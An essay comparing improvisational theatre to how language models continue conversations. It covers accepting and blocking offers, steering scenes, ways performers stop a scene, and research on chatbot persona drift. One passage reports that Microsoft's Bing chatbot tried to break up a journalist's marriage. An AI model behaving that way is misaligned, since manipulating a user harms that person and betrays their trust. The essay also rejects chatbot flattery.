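# Improvisation as a model of language-model role-play: accepting, building, and getting out of a role

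## What improvisers mean by accepting and building, and how a language model continues a conversation

In improvisational theatre, actors perform live without a script. They invent the characters, place and plot as they go, often from an audience suggestion. The scene stays coherent only if each actor treats what the others invent as real. If one actor addresses another as a doctor, the second actor plays a doctor from then on. Teachers of improvisation call their rule of thumb for this "yes, and", meaning that an actor accepts what a partner has established and adds something to it.

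A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, also works without a script. It produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. Several writers have therefore described chatbots as improvisers. The comparison raises the worry that once a chatbot has begun to talk like a jealous lover or defend a wrong answer, its own words might keep it in that role, because it continues from them. Human improvisers also accept and build, but they turn scenes in new directions and leave their roles when the show ends.

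### Offers, blocks and "yes, and"

Much of improvisers' vocabulary comes from Keith Johnstone, who developed his exercises at the Royal Court Theatre in London from the late 1950s. In *Impro*, first published in 1979, Johnstone (1981) called anything an actor does an "offer", including gestures and accidents as well as speech. If one actor yawns and the partner says, "Late, isn't it?", the reply makes the yawn an offer, even if the yawn meant nothing, and sets the scene at night. Johnstone told his actors never to think up an offer, but to assume that a partner had already made one.

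To accept an offer is to treat it as true in the scene. In one of Johnstone's examples, an actor suggests where the two characters have met, "wasn't it at the yacht club?", and the other answers, "I'm not a member." The second actor has accepted the offer even though his character denies something, because the answer treats the yacht club as real and adds that this man does not belong to it. A bad improviser, Johnstone adds, would have asked "what yacht club?" Characters can therefore quarrel while the actors accept each other's offers. An actor playing a servant called Perkins, whose employer has just told him to leave, can reply "No, Sir!" and still accept the offer, because the refusal confirms that Perkins is a servant and that the two characters are at odds.

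Johnstone defines a block as "anything that prevents the action from developing, or that wipes out your partner's premise". When a householder reports three feet of water in the basement and the plumber replies, "You ain't got a basement," the plumber wipes out the premise. In another scene, an actor has his trousers on back to front. His partner proposes to take them off, he shouts "No!", and the scene fizzles out. Agreement can also stop the action. If a heroine cries "Unhand me, Sir Jasper" and the villain tells her to do what she likes, he has agreed but left them with nothing to play, which Johnstone thinks is probably a block.

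Johnstone's book barely mentions "Yes, and," which appears in a parenthesis as the twin of "Yes, but," a game he credits to the American teacher Viola Spolin. He calls "Yes, and" an "accept-and-offer" game. One of his sample scenes shows the pattern. "Good morning!" says the first actor. "Good morning," says the second. "Great heavens! Frank! Did they let you out?" The second actor accepts by returning the greeting, then adds a name, a prison and a shared past. Cho and May (2020) needed a definition that paid annotators could apply to recorded dialogue. In *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, they define "Yes, and" as a reply that accepts what the previous line established, openly or by implication, and adds new relevant information. Some teachers dislike the slogan. Gary Schwartz has argued that Spolin never taught anything like it and that it leads to talky scenes.

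Improvisers also accept mishaps. An improviser who happens to be cast with a taller partner can say, "Simpkins! Didn't I forbid you ever to be taller than me?" Improvisers call this justifying, which means inventing a reason within the fiction that makes an odd or mistaken event fit.

Two of Johnstone's ideas resemble how a language model works. He compared the improviser to a man walking backwards, who sees where he has been and pays no attention to the future. The improviser gives the story a shape by reusing things from earlier in it, which Johnstone called reincorporation. He also had groups tell stories one word at a time. Each player has a continuation in mind, and the next player usually spoils it. In one example, the player who says "going" is thinking of the circus, but the next player says "away", and the sentence ends up describing a plan to explore a giant. Johnstone found that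 players who try to control where the story goes ruin it.

### One token at a time

A language model plays the word-at-a-time game with itself. In the first phase of training, pretraining, it learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, as Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers by the company that makes the chatbot Claude, explains. The pieces it predicts are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Engineers call a model that works this way autoregressive. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

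p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The text available to the model at any moment is its context. In a conversation, the context starts with the developer's instructions and the user's message, and each token of the reply depends on those and on the reply's earlier tokens.

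Some invented figures show how a chance choice becomes a premise. Suppose that after the question "Your name Smith?", a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3, and that a remark about Smith's wife has a probability of 0.1 after "Yes" and 0.001 after "No". Then "Yes" followed by the remark has a probability of 0.07, and "No" followed by the remark has a probability of 0.0003. If the model happens to draw "No", the remark becomes very unlikely, even though the model initially favoured "Yes" by more than two to one.

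The basic procedure adds tokens but never erases them. A model can go on to write "Actually, my name is Smith", much as an actor can correct a slip, but the "No" remains in the context and later tokens depend on both statements. Researchers call this influence of a model's earlier output on its next output self-conditioning. A user or another program can, however, delete a reply or open an empty conversation.

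Developers then train the model further so that it answers by default as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and the later training as bringing out and refining one of them. The model still produces text token by token, but in most contexts the most likely next line is now one that suits the assistant character. The model can still drift out of that character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

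A model's default behavior also shows when it plays a character. *ANIMASK* (2026) put six models into 40 simulated stories and compared each decision the character made with what the same model would do without the persona. The choices mostly matched. When they differed, the model without the persona was more cautious, and on one choice in six the character took the cautious option even though its persona called for pressing on. Personas held up better when they called for crossing a line. With five of the six models, the character did so at four such points in five. A model that stays in character through a long story may be doing little more than it would have done anyway, so staying in character does not by itself show that anything is keeping it there.

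Reasoning models, a more recent kind, write working notes before each reply, which users usually can't see in full. The model generates these notes token by token, as it does the reply, and they become part of the reply's context, so it still can't erase what it has written. But it can use the notes to draft a line, reject it and write another before it replies. Johnstone spent much of his teaching encouraging actors to drop this habit, because he thought that players who check a line first usually replace it with a duller one.

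### From real nonsense to "improv machines"

Johnstone contrasted improvisation with machine-like text. He held that a spontaneous reply is never nonsense, because it always reveals something about the person who makes it. His example of "genuine nonsense" was a passage that the mathematician Claude Shannon had assembled from word probabilities. It opens with a "frontal attack on an English writer" and becomes incoherent almost at once. Johnstone remarked that the unconscious does not produce text like this.

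The passage Johnstone borrowed comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon treated a source of messages as choosing one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend in general on the earlier choices, which is the formula above in words. For this passage, however, he let each word depend only on the word before it. *Chance Remarks* (Coupling, 1949), an article in *Astounding Science Fiction*, explains how to do this by hand. One takes a word, reads through a novel until it appears again, copies the word that follows, and then looks for that word in turn. Letting each word depend on more of the preceding words would have helped, but Shannon judged that the labour became enormous at the next stage.

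As a shortcut, Coupling showed each of twenty-one acquaintances only the last three words of a growing text, asked for a sentence that contained them, and kept the word that came next. The result starts as passable fiction ("When the morning broke after an orgy of abandon") and ends in fragments. In a later round he wrote a subject at the foot of every slip, where all the contributors could see it. The subject "salaries" yielded "Money isn't everything. However, we need considerably more incentive to produce efficiently" before the grammar broke down. He called the experiment drastic and unscientific, and it was, but the fixed subject guided each contributor roughly as a developer's standing instructions guide a chatbot today.

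Shannon's text is nonsense largely because each word was chosen by looking only at the one before it, so it could not sustain a premise such as the yacht club. A present-day chatbot takes in thousands of words of context at each step, which is enough to accept a premise on one page and reincorporate it several pages later. This removes the incoherence Johnstone was pointing at, but leaves open his other reason for the contrast, that an improviser's words come from somebody.

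Theatre people had begun working with chatbots on stage by 2017, when *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* described a robot-bodied chatbot that had appeared in some 30 improvised shows. *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (2021) tested a language model as narrator. The comparison reached general readers in May 2023, when Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in TIME that people think of chatbots as "improv machines". She was responding to the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She argued that the conversation so far is the script of a scene, which the chatbot has to continue in a fitting way. An actor who ad-libs a wish to be free reveals nothing about their own feelings, only that the line seemed to suit the scene. The same idea accounts for chatbots' confident falsehoods,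 since an improviser asked mid-scene to recite somebody's biography will give the facts that come to mind and make up the rest.

Toner chose the word "machine" deliberately because, on her account, a chatbot's persona has no person behind it, as an actor's part does. She concluded that nobody can persuade an improv machine to break character and say what is truly on its mind. It will respond to the attempt by taking on another persona, that of a chatbot talking to a human who wants to connect with it.

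This claim is harder to test than it looks, because any reply in a transcript could count as more acting. Even if a chatbot drops a pirate's voice when a user asks and goes back to answering as an assistant, the assistant counts as one more persona. A narrower claim can be tested, namely that a model cannot leave the role it is playing, return to the assistant character and correctly describe what it is and what it has been doing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes some relevant replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that was given occupations to play. Asked whether it was a large language model, it answered that it was, and that it was also an engineer who specialised in optimising systems. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from a pattern they associate with the assistant character, it answered with a flat no. These replies were selected,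 so they don't show how often the model answers this way. Still, in the first reply the model partly steps out of its role, which the narrower claim would not lead us to expect.

Toner doubted that the comparison would last. She wrote that more data and computing power might change what the systems could do, and that companies were finding ways to shape the outputs, from Microsoft's cap on replies per session to training against written principles. Enough of these changes might make the likeness to improv uninformative. The comparison is still in use, however. Tom Stafford's *"Yes, and" mode*, which draws on an essay that Henry Farrell published in August 2025, recasts as improv an account of chatbots as role-players by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, with Johnstone as the key reading. Stafford adds that a model, like a good improviser, is committed only to staying consistent with what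 has gone before. The 2026 essay by Marks and his colleagues still calls models ["actors or authors"]() and treats the assistant as one of their characters.

### What "trapped" can mean

Whether a model's earlier lines can trap it in a role depends on what "trap" means. In the weakest sense, earlier lines make further lines in the same role more likely. Given the formula, we should expect this of any model that has learned from coherent text. It is equally true of actors, since a scene in which one line had no bearing on the next would read like Shannon's sample text.

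A stronger sense is that the model does not notice that it is in a role or in error. For a program, "notice" has to mean something observable, such as correctly describing the role or error when a user asks a plain question or supplies the missing fact. An actor playing a ghost knows he is an actor but will deny it if another character asks, so a denial is stronger evidence that the model has not noticed when the question clearly comes from outside the scene.

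In the strongest sense, a model can't leave a role if no available move would get it out. One successful exit disproves this for that model in that setting, but repeated failures don't prove it, because some other attempt might have worked. It also matters who can make the move. A user can always start a new conversation, but that doesn't show what the model could have done by itself. A nonzero probability of leaving isn't enough either, if the model would leave only once in a billion replies.

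The weakest sense can hold without the other two. For example, a comedian deep in a farce feels the pull of every earlier line but knows it is a farce and can stop. Four questions help to tell the senses apart in a given scene or conversation. What had been established, and by whom? Could the performer steer, changing where the scene was going while keeping what was already true in it? Could the performer exit, either by ending the scene or by stepping out of it to speak as oneself (for a chatbot, at least as the assistant character)? What ended the scene or conversation?

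One of Johnstone's games illustrates these questions. His group would record one side of a dialogue, with pauses, and play it during a show to an actor who had never heard it. On one tape the voice belongs to an ant, which asks the actor to lift it up, offers to surrender, and sends its friend Willy into the actor's ear with a paper bag to burst against the eardrum. The tape establishes nearly everything. The actor can add detail in the pauses but can hardly change the scene's direction, because the next recorded line will play whatever he says. As Johnstone puts it, he must accept the tape or fail totally. He could still walk off, though that would end the sketch. The tape recorder has no way to leave the scene, and plays until the tape is finished or somebody presses the button.

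## The amputated leg scene: steering without rejecting an offer

One of Johnstone's examples suggests that an improviser can accept everything a partner says and still steer the scene. Two of his students played the same scene twice, and both times a doctor proposed to cut off a patient's leg. One version petered out. In the other, the patient changed the course of the scene with a single line, without rejecting anything the doctor had said.

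### The stalled version and the woodworm version

After the students stalled in the scene with the back-to-front trousers, Johnstone asked them to begin a similar one without blocking. The first actor cries out, which shows that something is wrong but not what. He then says his back hurts. His partner replies, "No, it doesn't," which Johnstone attributes to still wanting a scene about trousers. The partner notices the block and withdraws it, but by then the first actor has given up on the back and says he is having trouble with his leg. Johnstone counts this as a block too, although the actor is blocking his own idea.

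The partner says he is afraid he will have to amputate. This makes him some kind of surgeon and gives the patient something to fear, but leaves open whether he will operate. "You can't do that, Doctor," says the patient. He has confirmed his partner's profession but given him no reason to stop, so the doctor asks for one. The patient answers with a pun, that he is rather attached to the leg, which adds nothing about the leg, the doctor or himself. The actor playing the doctor, losing heart, says only "Come, man." The patient then reports a growth on his arm, and the leg is dropped, as the back was. Each actor found the other hard to work with, and neither knew why until Johnstone, who had written the dialogue down, took them through it.

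The pun and the switch to the arm damaged the scene more than the patient's refusal did. A patient who doesn't want to lose his leg has still accepted that the doctor means to take it. If he had answered "Why not?" with "You took the other one this morning," he would still have been refusing, but the doctor would have had plenty to play with. Johnstone warns that audiences tend to laugh at a joke or a first block, and that their laughter tempts players to continue until the audience is irritated and bored.

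The woodworm version opens with the same cry. "It's my leg, Doctor," says the patient, which makes his partner a doctor and the leg the problem. The doctor thinks the leg looks nasty and says he will have to amputate. "It's the one you amputated last time, Doctor," says the patient. Johnstone points out that this is not a block, because the patient has accepted the amputation. He has also moved it into the past, so the two men now have a history, and the doctor apparently doesn't recognise the leg as one he amputated. The players haven't yet explained how a missing leg can hurt.

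The doctor asks whether the pain is in the patient's wooden leg, though nobody had said the leg was wooden. The patient says it is, and the doctor asks whether he knows what this means, hinting at bad news without saying what it is. "Not woodworm, Doctor!" says the patient. With this line the player proposes woodworm while his character begs for it to be something else. The doctor confirms it and says they must remove the leg before the woodworm spreads to the rest of the patient, so the amputation returns with a better reason. Then the patient's chair collapses, and the doctor cries that the woodworm is spreading to the furniture.

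Both actors steered the scene. The patient put the amputation in the past, the doctor made the leg wooden, and the patient thought of woodworm. Probably neither of them had woodworm in mind when the scene began.

### The player's yes and the character's no

Accepting is something a player does, and agreeing is something a character does. The two can come apart, which gives four combinations:

| | The character agrees | The character refuses |
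|---|---|---|
| **The player accepts** | The patient says that yes, the pain is in his wooden leg. | Perkins the servant, told to leave, says "No, Sir!" |
| **The player blocks** | Sir Jasper lets his captive go as soon as she asks. | A man who has brought an elephant shouts that it is not there for gelding. |

The employer has also complained that Perkins is incompetent, and the refusal doesn't contradict this. The only thing left unsettled is whether Perkins will go, and the two characters can fight over that for as long as the actors like.

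Ordinary conversation works in much the same way. In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker imagines that Alice tells Bob she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob objects that the sister can take a bus. He has rejected Alice's excuse, but both of them now take it for granted that she has a sister, just as the job remains part of the scene after Perkins's "No, Sir!"

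Sir Jasper does the reverse when his captive cries "Unhand me" and he lets her go. He does what her character wants but takes away what the actress needs. Johnstone expected this to get a laugh and cause bad feeling between the players. The scene might still recover if the captive took offence at how quickly Sir Jasper gave up. Another Sir Jasper does better a few pages later, in a scene improvised in verse. He has taken his captive's crutches, and when she begs him to let her go, he replies that he will not be robbed of his revenge and will sacrifice her at Stonehenge. But the actor only announced the sacrifice, and Johnstone had to call out to him to do it.

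In the elephant scene, one actor had brought an elephant, and his partner asked, "For the gelding?" He shouted "No!", which was a refusal by both the character and the player. The audience groaned because they had begun to imagine the gelding and the scene had now dropped it. The character could have refused while the player kept the idea in the scene, for instance by saying that nobody had found the last vet who tried.

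The improviser's rule applies to the players, so it doesn't justify a chatbot flattering its user by endorsing every idea. The rule also doesn't guarantee players a way to stop a scene altogether, which takes other methods.

### Ways to change course

The doctor's cry about the furniture is an example of justifying, because it made the chair's collapse part of the story. Johnstone doesn't say whether the collapse was an accident. He compares it with a chair that gave way under one of Stanislavsky's actors. Stanislavsky scolded the actor for failing to carry on and apologise to the character whose house he was in. An apology would have kept that scene on its existing course, whereas the woodworm turned a medical problem into a threat to everything made of wood. Justifying can also resolve contradictions that the players create themselves. In a list of rules of thumb for improvisers, Dan Goldstein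 (1996) imagines three actors who mime the same refrigerator in three different places. If a character curses whoever put it on rollers, all three positions make sense.

A slip in Johnstone's own book could be handled the same way. In the scene with the escaped prisoner, one actor greets him as Frank and calls him Charlie two speeches later. Neither the actors nor Johnstone remark on it. A partner could have made one of the names an alias, which would have worked the mistake into the story.

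Players can also steer by bringing back something from earlier. Johnstone tells a story in which he escapes from a bear by rowing to an island, where he finds a beautiful girl in a hut. He could go on adding adventures for ever, but instead he looks out of the window and sees the bear rowing across in a second boat. The bear was already part of the story, but its return turns a love scene back into a chase. Johnstone therefore advises storytellers who get stuck to look back for something to reuse, rather than forwards for something new.

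A change of status can redirect a scene without changing any of its facts. Goldstein defines the higher-status character as the one with more influence or control over the situation. In one of Johnstone's scenes, a dentist is in charge of a patient with a bad molar, until the patient asks whether the regular dentist is on holiday and says this one seems rather young. "Just out of dental school, Sir," says the dentist. He is still the dentist and the tooth still hurts, but the patient now has reason to doubt him. The patient with the wooden leg does something similar when he reminds his doctor of the previous operation.

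The boldest way to steer is with a strong new offer. The player who makes it needn't know where it leads, and Johnstone recommends lines such as "All right, where's the parcel?" because everyone will want to know what happens next. A strong offer can also be a strong reaction to a weak one. When the escaped prisoner remarks that his host has had the place redecorated, the host reacts as if he had been asked who paid for it. He starts to talk about money, promises the prisoner his share and says that cutting him out was someone else's idea. In a game that Johnstone's group called "It's Tuesday", players react as strongly as they can to a weak offer. One player mentions that it is Tuesday, and the other realises that this is the day a fortune-teller said he would die, staggers into the audience, and dies with the words "Feed the goldfish." His partner then flies into a jealous rage about the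 goldfish.

### What each line leaves open

Stalnaker's account of conversation helps explain why the patient could change the scene without contradicting the doctor. A statement is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a statement, in his sense, means treating it as true for some reason, and believing it is just one possible reason. So the actor who plays the patient can feel his own healthy leg and still accept that it is wooden.

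One can picture the common ground as the set of possibilities that fit everything the speakers have accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty and Barney, who agree that the day will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough for swimming. When Betty reports a forecast of 24°C, the possibilities in which it is too cold drop out. If C is the set of possibilities still open, and P is the set in which the new statement is true, then accepting the statement leaves

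C′ = C ∩ P

which means the possibilities that belong to both sets.

Suppose that in the woodworm version the painful leg could be the one the patient was born with, one that a surgeon cut off and reattached, or a wooden replacement, and that by the end of the scene it either comes off or stays on. That makes six possibilities.

| Move | What the leg can still be | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
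| The patient complains of his leg | original, reattached or wooden | 6 |
| The doctor says he will have to amputate | original, reattached or wooden | 6 |
| The patient says the doctor amputated it last time | reattached or wooden | 4 |
| The doctor asks about the wooden leg, and the patient says yes | wooden | 2 |
| The doctor diagnoses woodworm and says the leg must come off | wooden | 2 |

The doctor's announcement doesn't remove the leg, because he has only stated a plan, which something may still prevent. The patient's line about the last operation establishes that the original leg was amputated, but leaves the doctor to decide what is there now. He could have said the leg had been sewn back on badly, perhaps back to front, and the scene would have been about his incompetence. He made it wooden instead, and the scene became about an infestation. Steering here means choosing among the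 possibilities that earlier lines have left open.

In the stalled version, the patient refuses, makes his pun and mentions his arm, but there are still six possibilities for the leg.

A player who wipes out a premise asks for a possibility that has already gone. If the doctor had answered the line about the last operation with "I've never seen you before in my life," he would have been trying to bring back the original leg. (If he had edged towards the door as he said it, the audience might have taken him for a guilty man telling a lie, and the operation would have stood.)

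The table doesn't show how the leg became wooden, because nobody announced that it was. The doctor spoke of "your wooden leg" as if both of them knew about it. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called the principle behind this the rule of accommodation. When someone says something that makes sense only on an assumption the others haven't yet made, they tend to start making it, within limits and provided nobody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, or "balls", but setting off after three doesn't change the count to four. In a scene, asking "Where's the parcel?" is enough to establish that there is a parcel.

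Conversation and improvisation differ in how they treat Lewis's proviso about objections. Somebody who hears a remark about the king of France can block the assumption that France has one king by replying, "But France has three kings!" Johnstone's bad improviser makes the same kind of objection by asking "what yacht club?" Improvisers who follow "yes, and" agree in advance not to object in this way, but they can still disagree in every other way.

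Lewis also described two people planning to steal plutonium from a plant. When one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate," a getaway car becomes part of the plan, unless the other suggests mopeds would be better. The planners may not intend to carry out the theft, and may only want to show that the plant needs better security. One of them can plan to shoot a guard and add that he is glad he won't really do it. Lewis therefore distinguished what is in the plan from what the planners take to be true. An improvised scene needs the same distinction, between what is true for the patient and what is true for the actor who plays him.

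Derek Ball's *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* (2018) draws a further consequence from Lewis's theory, that what a speaker says depends partly on how the conversation continues. When the patient in the scene says "my leg", the audience presumably imagines a leg of flesh, but three lines later he turns out to have meant a wooden one. Similarly, whether the refusal in the stalled version, "You can't do that, Doctor", holds up the action depends on what the patient says when the doctor asks why not.

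A language model can add to a conversation but can't erase the earlier lines. "It's the one you amputated last time" is an addition, and it depends on the earlier lines as heavily as the refusal does, so a program that only continues a text could steer in the same way. Only observation can show whether such a line is ever likely enough for a model to produce it.

The calculation doesn't show whether a reply improves the scene. The patient could have ruled out just as many possibilities by giving his shoe size, and that wouldn't have helped. The calculation also doesn't show what is wrong with Sir Jasper's reply, because letting the captive go is consistent with everything the players have established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism, that a set of possibilities alone doesn't distinguish a promise from a statement of fact. It mentions a proposal by the linguist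 Paul Portner to add a to-do list, which grows when somebody gives a command. "Unhand me" would go on that list, and Sir Jasper's trouble is that he crosses it off at once and has nothing else to do. The encyclopedia considers such additions ad hoc, but this one is useful for describing a scene.

### The quarrel over the rule

Mick Napier, who founded the Annoyance Theatre in Chicago, thinks improvisers should not rely on rules like these. In his handbook *Improvise*, he argues that following the rules students learn first does not make a scene good, and that these rules do harm by leaving players powerless. He found that "yes, and" led more often to weak, polite scenes than to strong ones. He advises players to do something, check what they did, and hold on to it. He thinks players support their partners best by being powerful themselves.

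Johnstone's exercises partly support him. In the game "Yes, but", one player asks questions and the other must answer "Yes, but" and add something. A cautious player, asked whether that is his dog, says yes, but he is thinking of selling the dog. Asked whether the dog is healthy, he says yes, but a vet can check. He follows the form, and probably nobody laughs. Johnstone then plays the game against himself at speed and answers "You took my money!" with "Yes, but I've spent it." Both players follow the same form, so it can't explain why only the second succeeds. Johnstone's explanation is that the cautious player works out his answer before he speaks.

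Johnstone also had uses for blocking. In a game called "Two Places", one actor waits at a bus stop while another insists that the stage is his living room, and Johnstone found the results very funny. He sometimes ordered both players to block everything, as in a scene where one is about to take a piano exam and the other has come for a flying lesson. Their morale held up better than usual because the teacher had ordered the blocks, so neither player took them personally. They also found it hard to keep blocking. When one player asked about the other's bathing costume and the other replied that he always wore one, Johnstone interrupted to point out that the second player had accepted the bathing costume.

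The Upright Citizens Brigade, a comedy group with its own training school, keeps "yes, and" but limits it to building an ordinary situation. Players then watch for the first unusual thing to happen and look for the "game" of the scene, the pattern that follows from it. They make the pattern more extreme each time it returns. Goldstein recommends asking "If this is true, then what else is true?" for the same purpose. He imagines a man who can only dial wrong numbers. The man can't reach the fire brigade when his house is burning, and when he tries to call his girlfriend he keeps getting the same other woman, who begins to flirt with him. In the woodworm version, the unusual thing is a wooden leg that hurts. If wood can fall ill, the leg can presumably infect a chair.

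A game can consist entirely of refusals. Goldstein's example comes from the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, in which a guitarist shows an interviewer a guitar he has never played. He forbids the interviewer to touch it, then to point at it, and finally to look at it. Each refusal builds on the one before. Some improvisers acknowledge that players who search too hard for the game can miss it.

Goldstein, who also defends the rule, argues that many examples of successful denial are not denials. In a sword fight, one character boasts that his sword is certified the sharpest in the land, and his opponent asks, "You mean you don't import your swords?" The opponent has accepted the certificate and turned it into something to be ashamed of. Saying the certificate was false would have been a denial. Other cases depend on what the audience already knows. If one actor calls "Periscope down" and another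 tells him they are in a helicopter, the correction normally wrecks the scene. But if the players have already shown that the pilot lives in a world of his own, like Don Quixote, his assistant can correct him without harming the scene. Goldstein adds that justifying can repair any denial, though he considers justifying a real skill.

The reply works for the sword fight, where anyone can tell the acceptance from the denial as soon as the actor speaks. It is less convincing if defenders decide what counts as acceptance only after seeing whether a scene succeeds, because then no scene could count against the rule. Johnstone's definition of a block is open to this objection because it includes anything that prevents the action from developing, and players often can't tell whether a reply has done that until a line or two later. The part of his definition about wiping out a partner's premise is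 easier to apply, because a player can check for it before answering.

Napier's main point still holds after the reply, because a player can accept every premise and still be dull. Goldstein overstates the opposite case when he writes that players can "almost guarantee" a good improvisation if each speaks one line at a time and bases it on the last thing the other character said. The cautious owner of the dog does exactly that and is still dull. Neither man bases his claim on a comparison of scenes played with and without the rule. Their advice comes from practice, which differs from one theatre to the next. Jonas McLean (2019), in *Can I Get a Volunteer*, observes that the well-known handbooks mostly teach a single style, and that *Truth in Comedy*, one of the most influential, came from a Chicago company founded largely in protest at how another one improvised. Goldstein does not seem to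 have regarded Napier as an opponent, since in his list of rules he quotes with approval Napier's description of improvisation as being completely OK with not knowing what you are doing.

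## How improvisers stop a scene, and when the rule has failed them

The woodworm line changed the direction of the amputation scene but could not have ended it, because every offer the two players accepted gave them more to play. Ending a scene takes a different kind of move. Improvisers have several, which differ mainly in who makes them.

### Who ends a scene

A player inside the scene can end it by having the character leave. *How to End Improv Scenes Without Being a D!@k*, a page of advice from the Chicago comedy theatre The Second City, describes walking off as the only certain way to force an ending. If the story is over and the lights stay up, it advises the player to look at the others, say "Wow, that was weird. Hey look, a puppy," and go. In a scene with a large cast, everyone can drift off except one player, who waits through an awkward silence and then says almost anything, with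 "Pants" as the page's recommendation.

A character's exit doesn't always end the scene, because the others can follow him, call him back, or stay and talk about him. Players therefore also rely on colleagues who are not in the scene. An "edit" is a move by which a player changes or ends a scene. In a sweep edit, one of these colleagues crosses the stage in front of the actors to show that the scene is over. In Tokyo Comedy Store's *Improv Terms for TCS Improv Foundation Workshop*, a glossary for beginners, the lighting director follows the sweep with a blackout.

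A tag-out releases only one player. A colleague taps an actor on the shoulder and that actor leaves, while the other stays in character and meets somebody new in another place or time. If a colleague had tagged out the patient with the wooden leg, the doctor might next have appeared at home, looking anxiously at the dining table. Other edits are shouted from offstage. Tokyo Comedy Store's *Scenic Improv Long-form Edits* describes one in which somebody calls "Cut to" and names a new scene, then calls "Cut back!" to resume the first. The same list warns against using these edits in improvised plays, because they destroy the illusion that the audience is watching a play.

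A colleague has to decide to end the scene, and each may wait for another to do it. For scenes that have gone seven minutes without a laugh, People and Chairs, a blog about improvisation, advises players to replace the thought "Someone should edit this" with "I should edit this", where "edit" means end the scene. It says the best time to edit is usually before either thought occurs. If nobody else ends the scene, The Second City suggests that a player in it do so by running off in one direction and sweeping back in the other.

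A director or teacher can interrupt too, as Johnstone did throughout his classes. The first chapter of his *Impro for Storytellers* covers Theatresports, his competitive form of improvisation, in which judges can end a dull scene by sounding a horn. The lighting operator can perhaps stop a scene most effectively by turning off the lights, since it can hardly continue once the audience can't see it.

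All these people are judging whether the scene has run its course. A player may also need to stop a scene that is going well, because someone is hurt, frightened or about to fall off the stage. That player can't wait for a laugh or a good exit line, and the others may not want to stop.

### Stopping a player who accepts everything

Johnstone admired actors who could accept any accident, such as the collapsing chair, and make it part of the story. The same skill makes it hard to get out of a scene by talking. A player's cry of "Stop, you're hurting me" would fit many scenes, so a partner who has learned to treat everything as an offer may reply, "That's what the last one said." The partner has responded as trained, whereas a less skilled improviser would probably have stopped to ask what was wrong.

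Johnstone retells a case from the rehearsals of Vakhtangov, a Russian director and Stanislavsky's favourite pupil. Two actors had found lively comic characters, and Vakhtangov set them a scene between a dentist and his patient. The actor cast as the patient panicked, stepped out of character and said he didn't want to do it. Vakhtangov gravely asked the others what the dentists had to say to that. The actor playing the dentist answered in character that medical history contained many patients who refused treatment, and that refusal was a sure sign of illness. He said they would have to extract the teeth through the ears and nostrils as well as the mouth.

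It is a very good reply, and the actor may have come to no harm. But he had left the fiction and spoken for himself, and his partner treated his refusal as a symptom. The director could have excused him but handed his refusal back to the players instead. So stepping out of character only works if the other people in the room treat the player as having stepped out, and they are more likely to do that if they have agreed in advance how a player shows it.

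Some invented figures show how much the choice of word matters. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, a character says "stop" in fifty, and in one more a player says it and means it. A partner with only the word to go on would be right to take it as real once in 51 times. If the group agrees to use "cut" instead, and characters say "cut" in only one scene, the word is real half the time. If players never say it in character, it is always real. A partner could instead check every "stop", since ignoring a real one does more harm than interrupting a pretend one, but that would interrupt fifty scenes unnecessarily. Tone of voice helps less than it would elsewhere, because actors practise sounding as if they mean it.

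People also have to recognise the signal. Highwire Improv's *Helping The Audience Out* describes how newcomers to the company's Baltimore shows often did nothing when a player swept a scene, because they didn't know that running across the stage meant the scene was over. The host then told a Saturday audience to applaud when they saw it, and they did. The company had only recently noticed that the sweep was a convention, because its regular audiences knew it so well.

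A word can also stop a scene without letting the players out of the fiction. In the game Freeze Tag, which the teacher Jimmy Carrane describes, a player outside the scene shouts "Freeze" and both actors hold still at once. The player then takes over one actor's position and starts an entirely different scene. Because these players take the word to mean that a new scene is starting, it would be a poor way to report a real injury.

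### "Cut", "brake" and other calls

Players of live-action role-playing games, or larps, use calls to stop or soften a scene. They act out their characters in person, usually among other players rather than for an audience, and the scenes can include fights, interrogations and torture. Two of the best-known calls, "cut" and "brake", come from Nordic larps, according to *Safety and Calibration tools*, a guide from the games convention Big Bad Con. "Cut" stops the scene, and "brake" asks the others to ease off while the scene continues.

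*Are You Crying for Real or Just Pretending*, an article on the role-playing blog Gnome Stew, explains why larpers call "cut" and not "stop". A character might say "stop" when the player doesn't want the scene to stop. "Slow down" is ambiguous in the same way, so players say "brake" or "largo", the musical term for slow. The author still thinks "slower" is a reasonable choice because it's easy to remember, and forgetting the call could have serious consequences. A distinctive hand gesture made at the same time makes it clear that the player is speaking, not the character.

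An unusual word is less likely to turn up in dialogue, but a frightened player may not think of it. By Night Studios' *OK Check-In* therefore requires players to practise the words and gestures several times before a game begins, and to take the practice seriously. Gnome Stew's *A Larp Approach to Practicing Tabletop Safety* describes players at a larp set in the 1920s who spent serious time on this kind of rehearsal, and adds that tabletop players don't usually do so.

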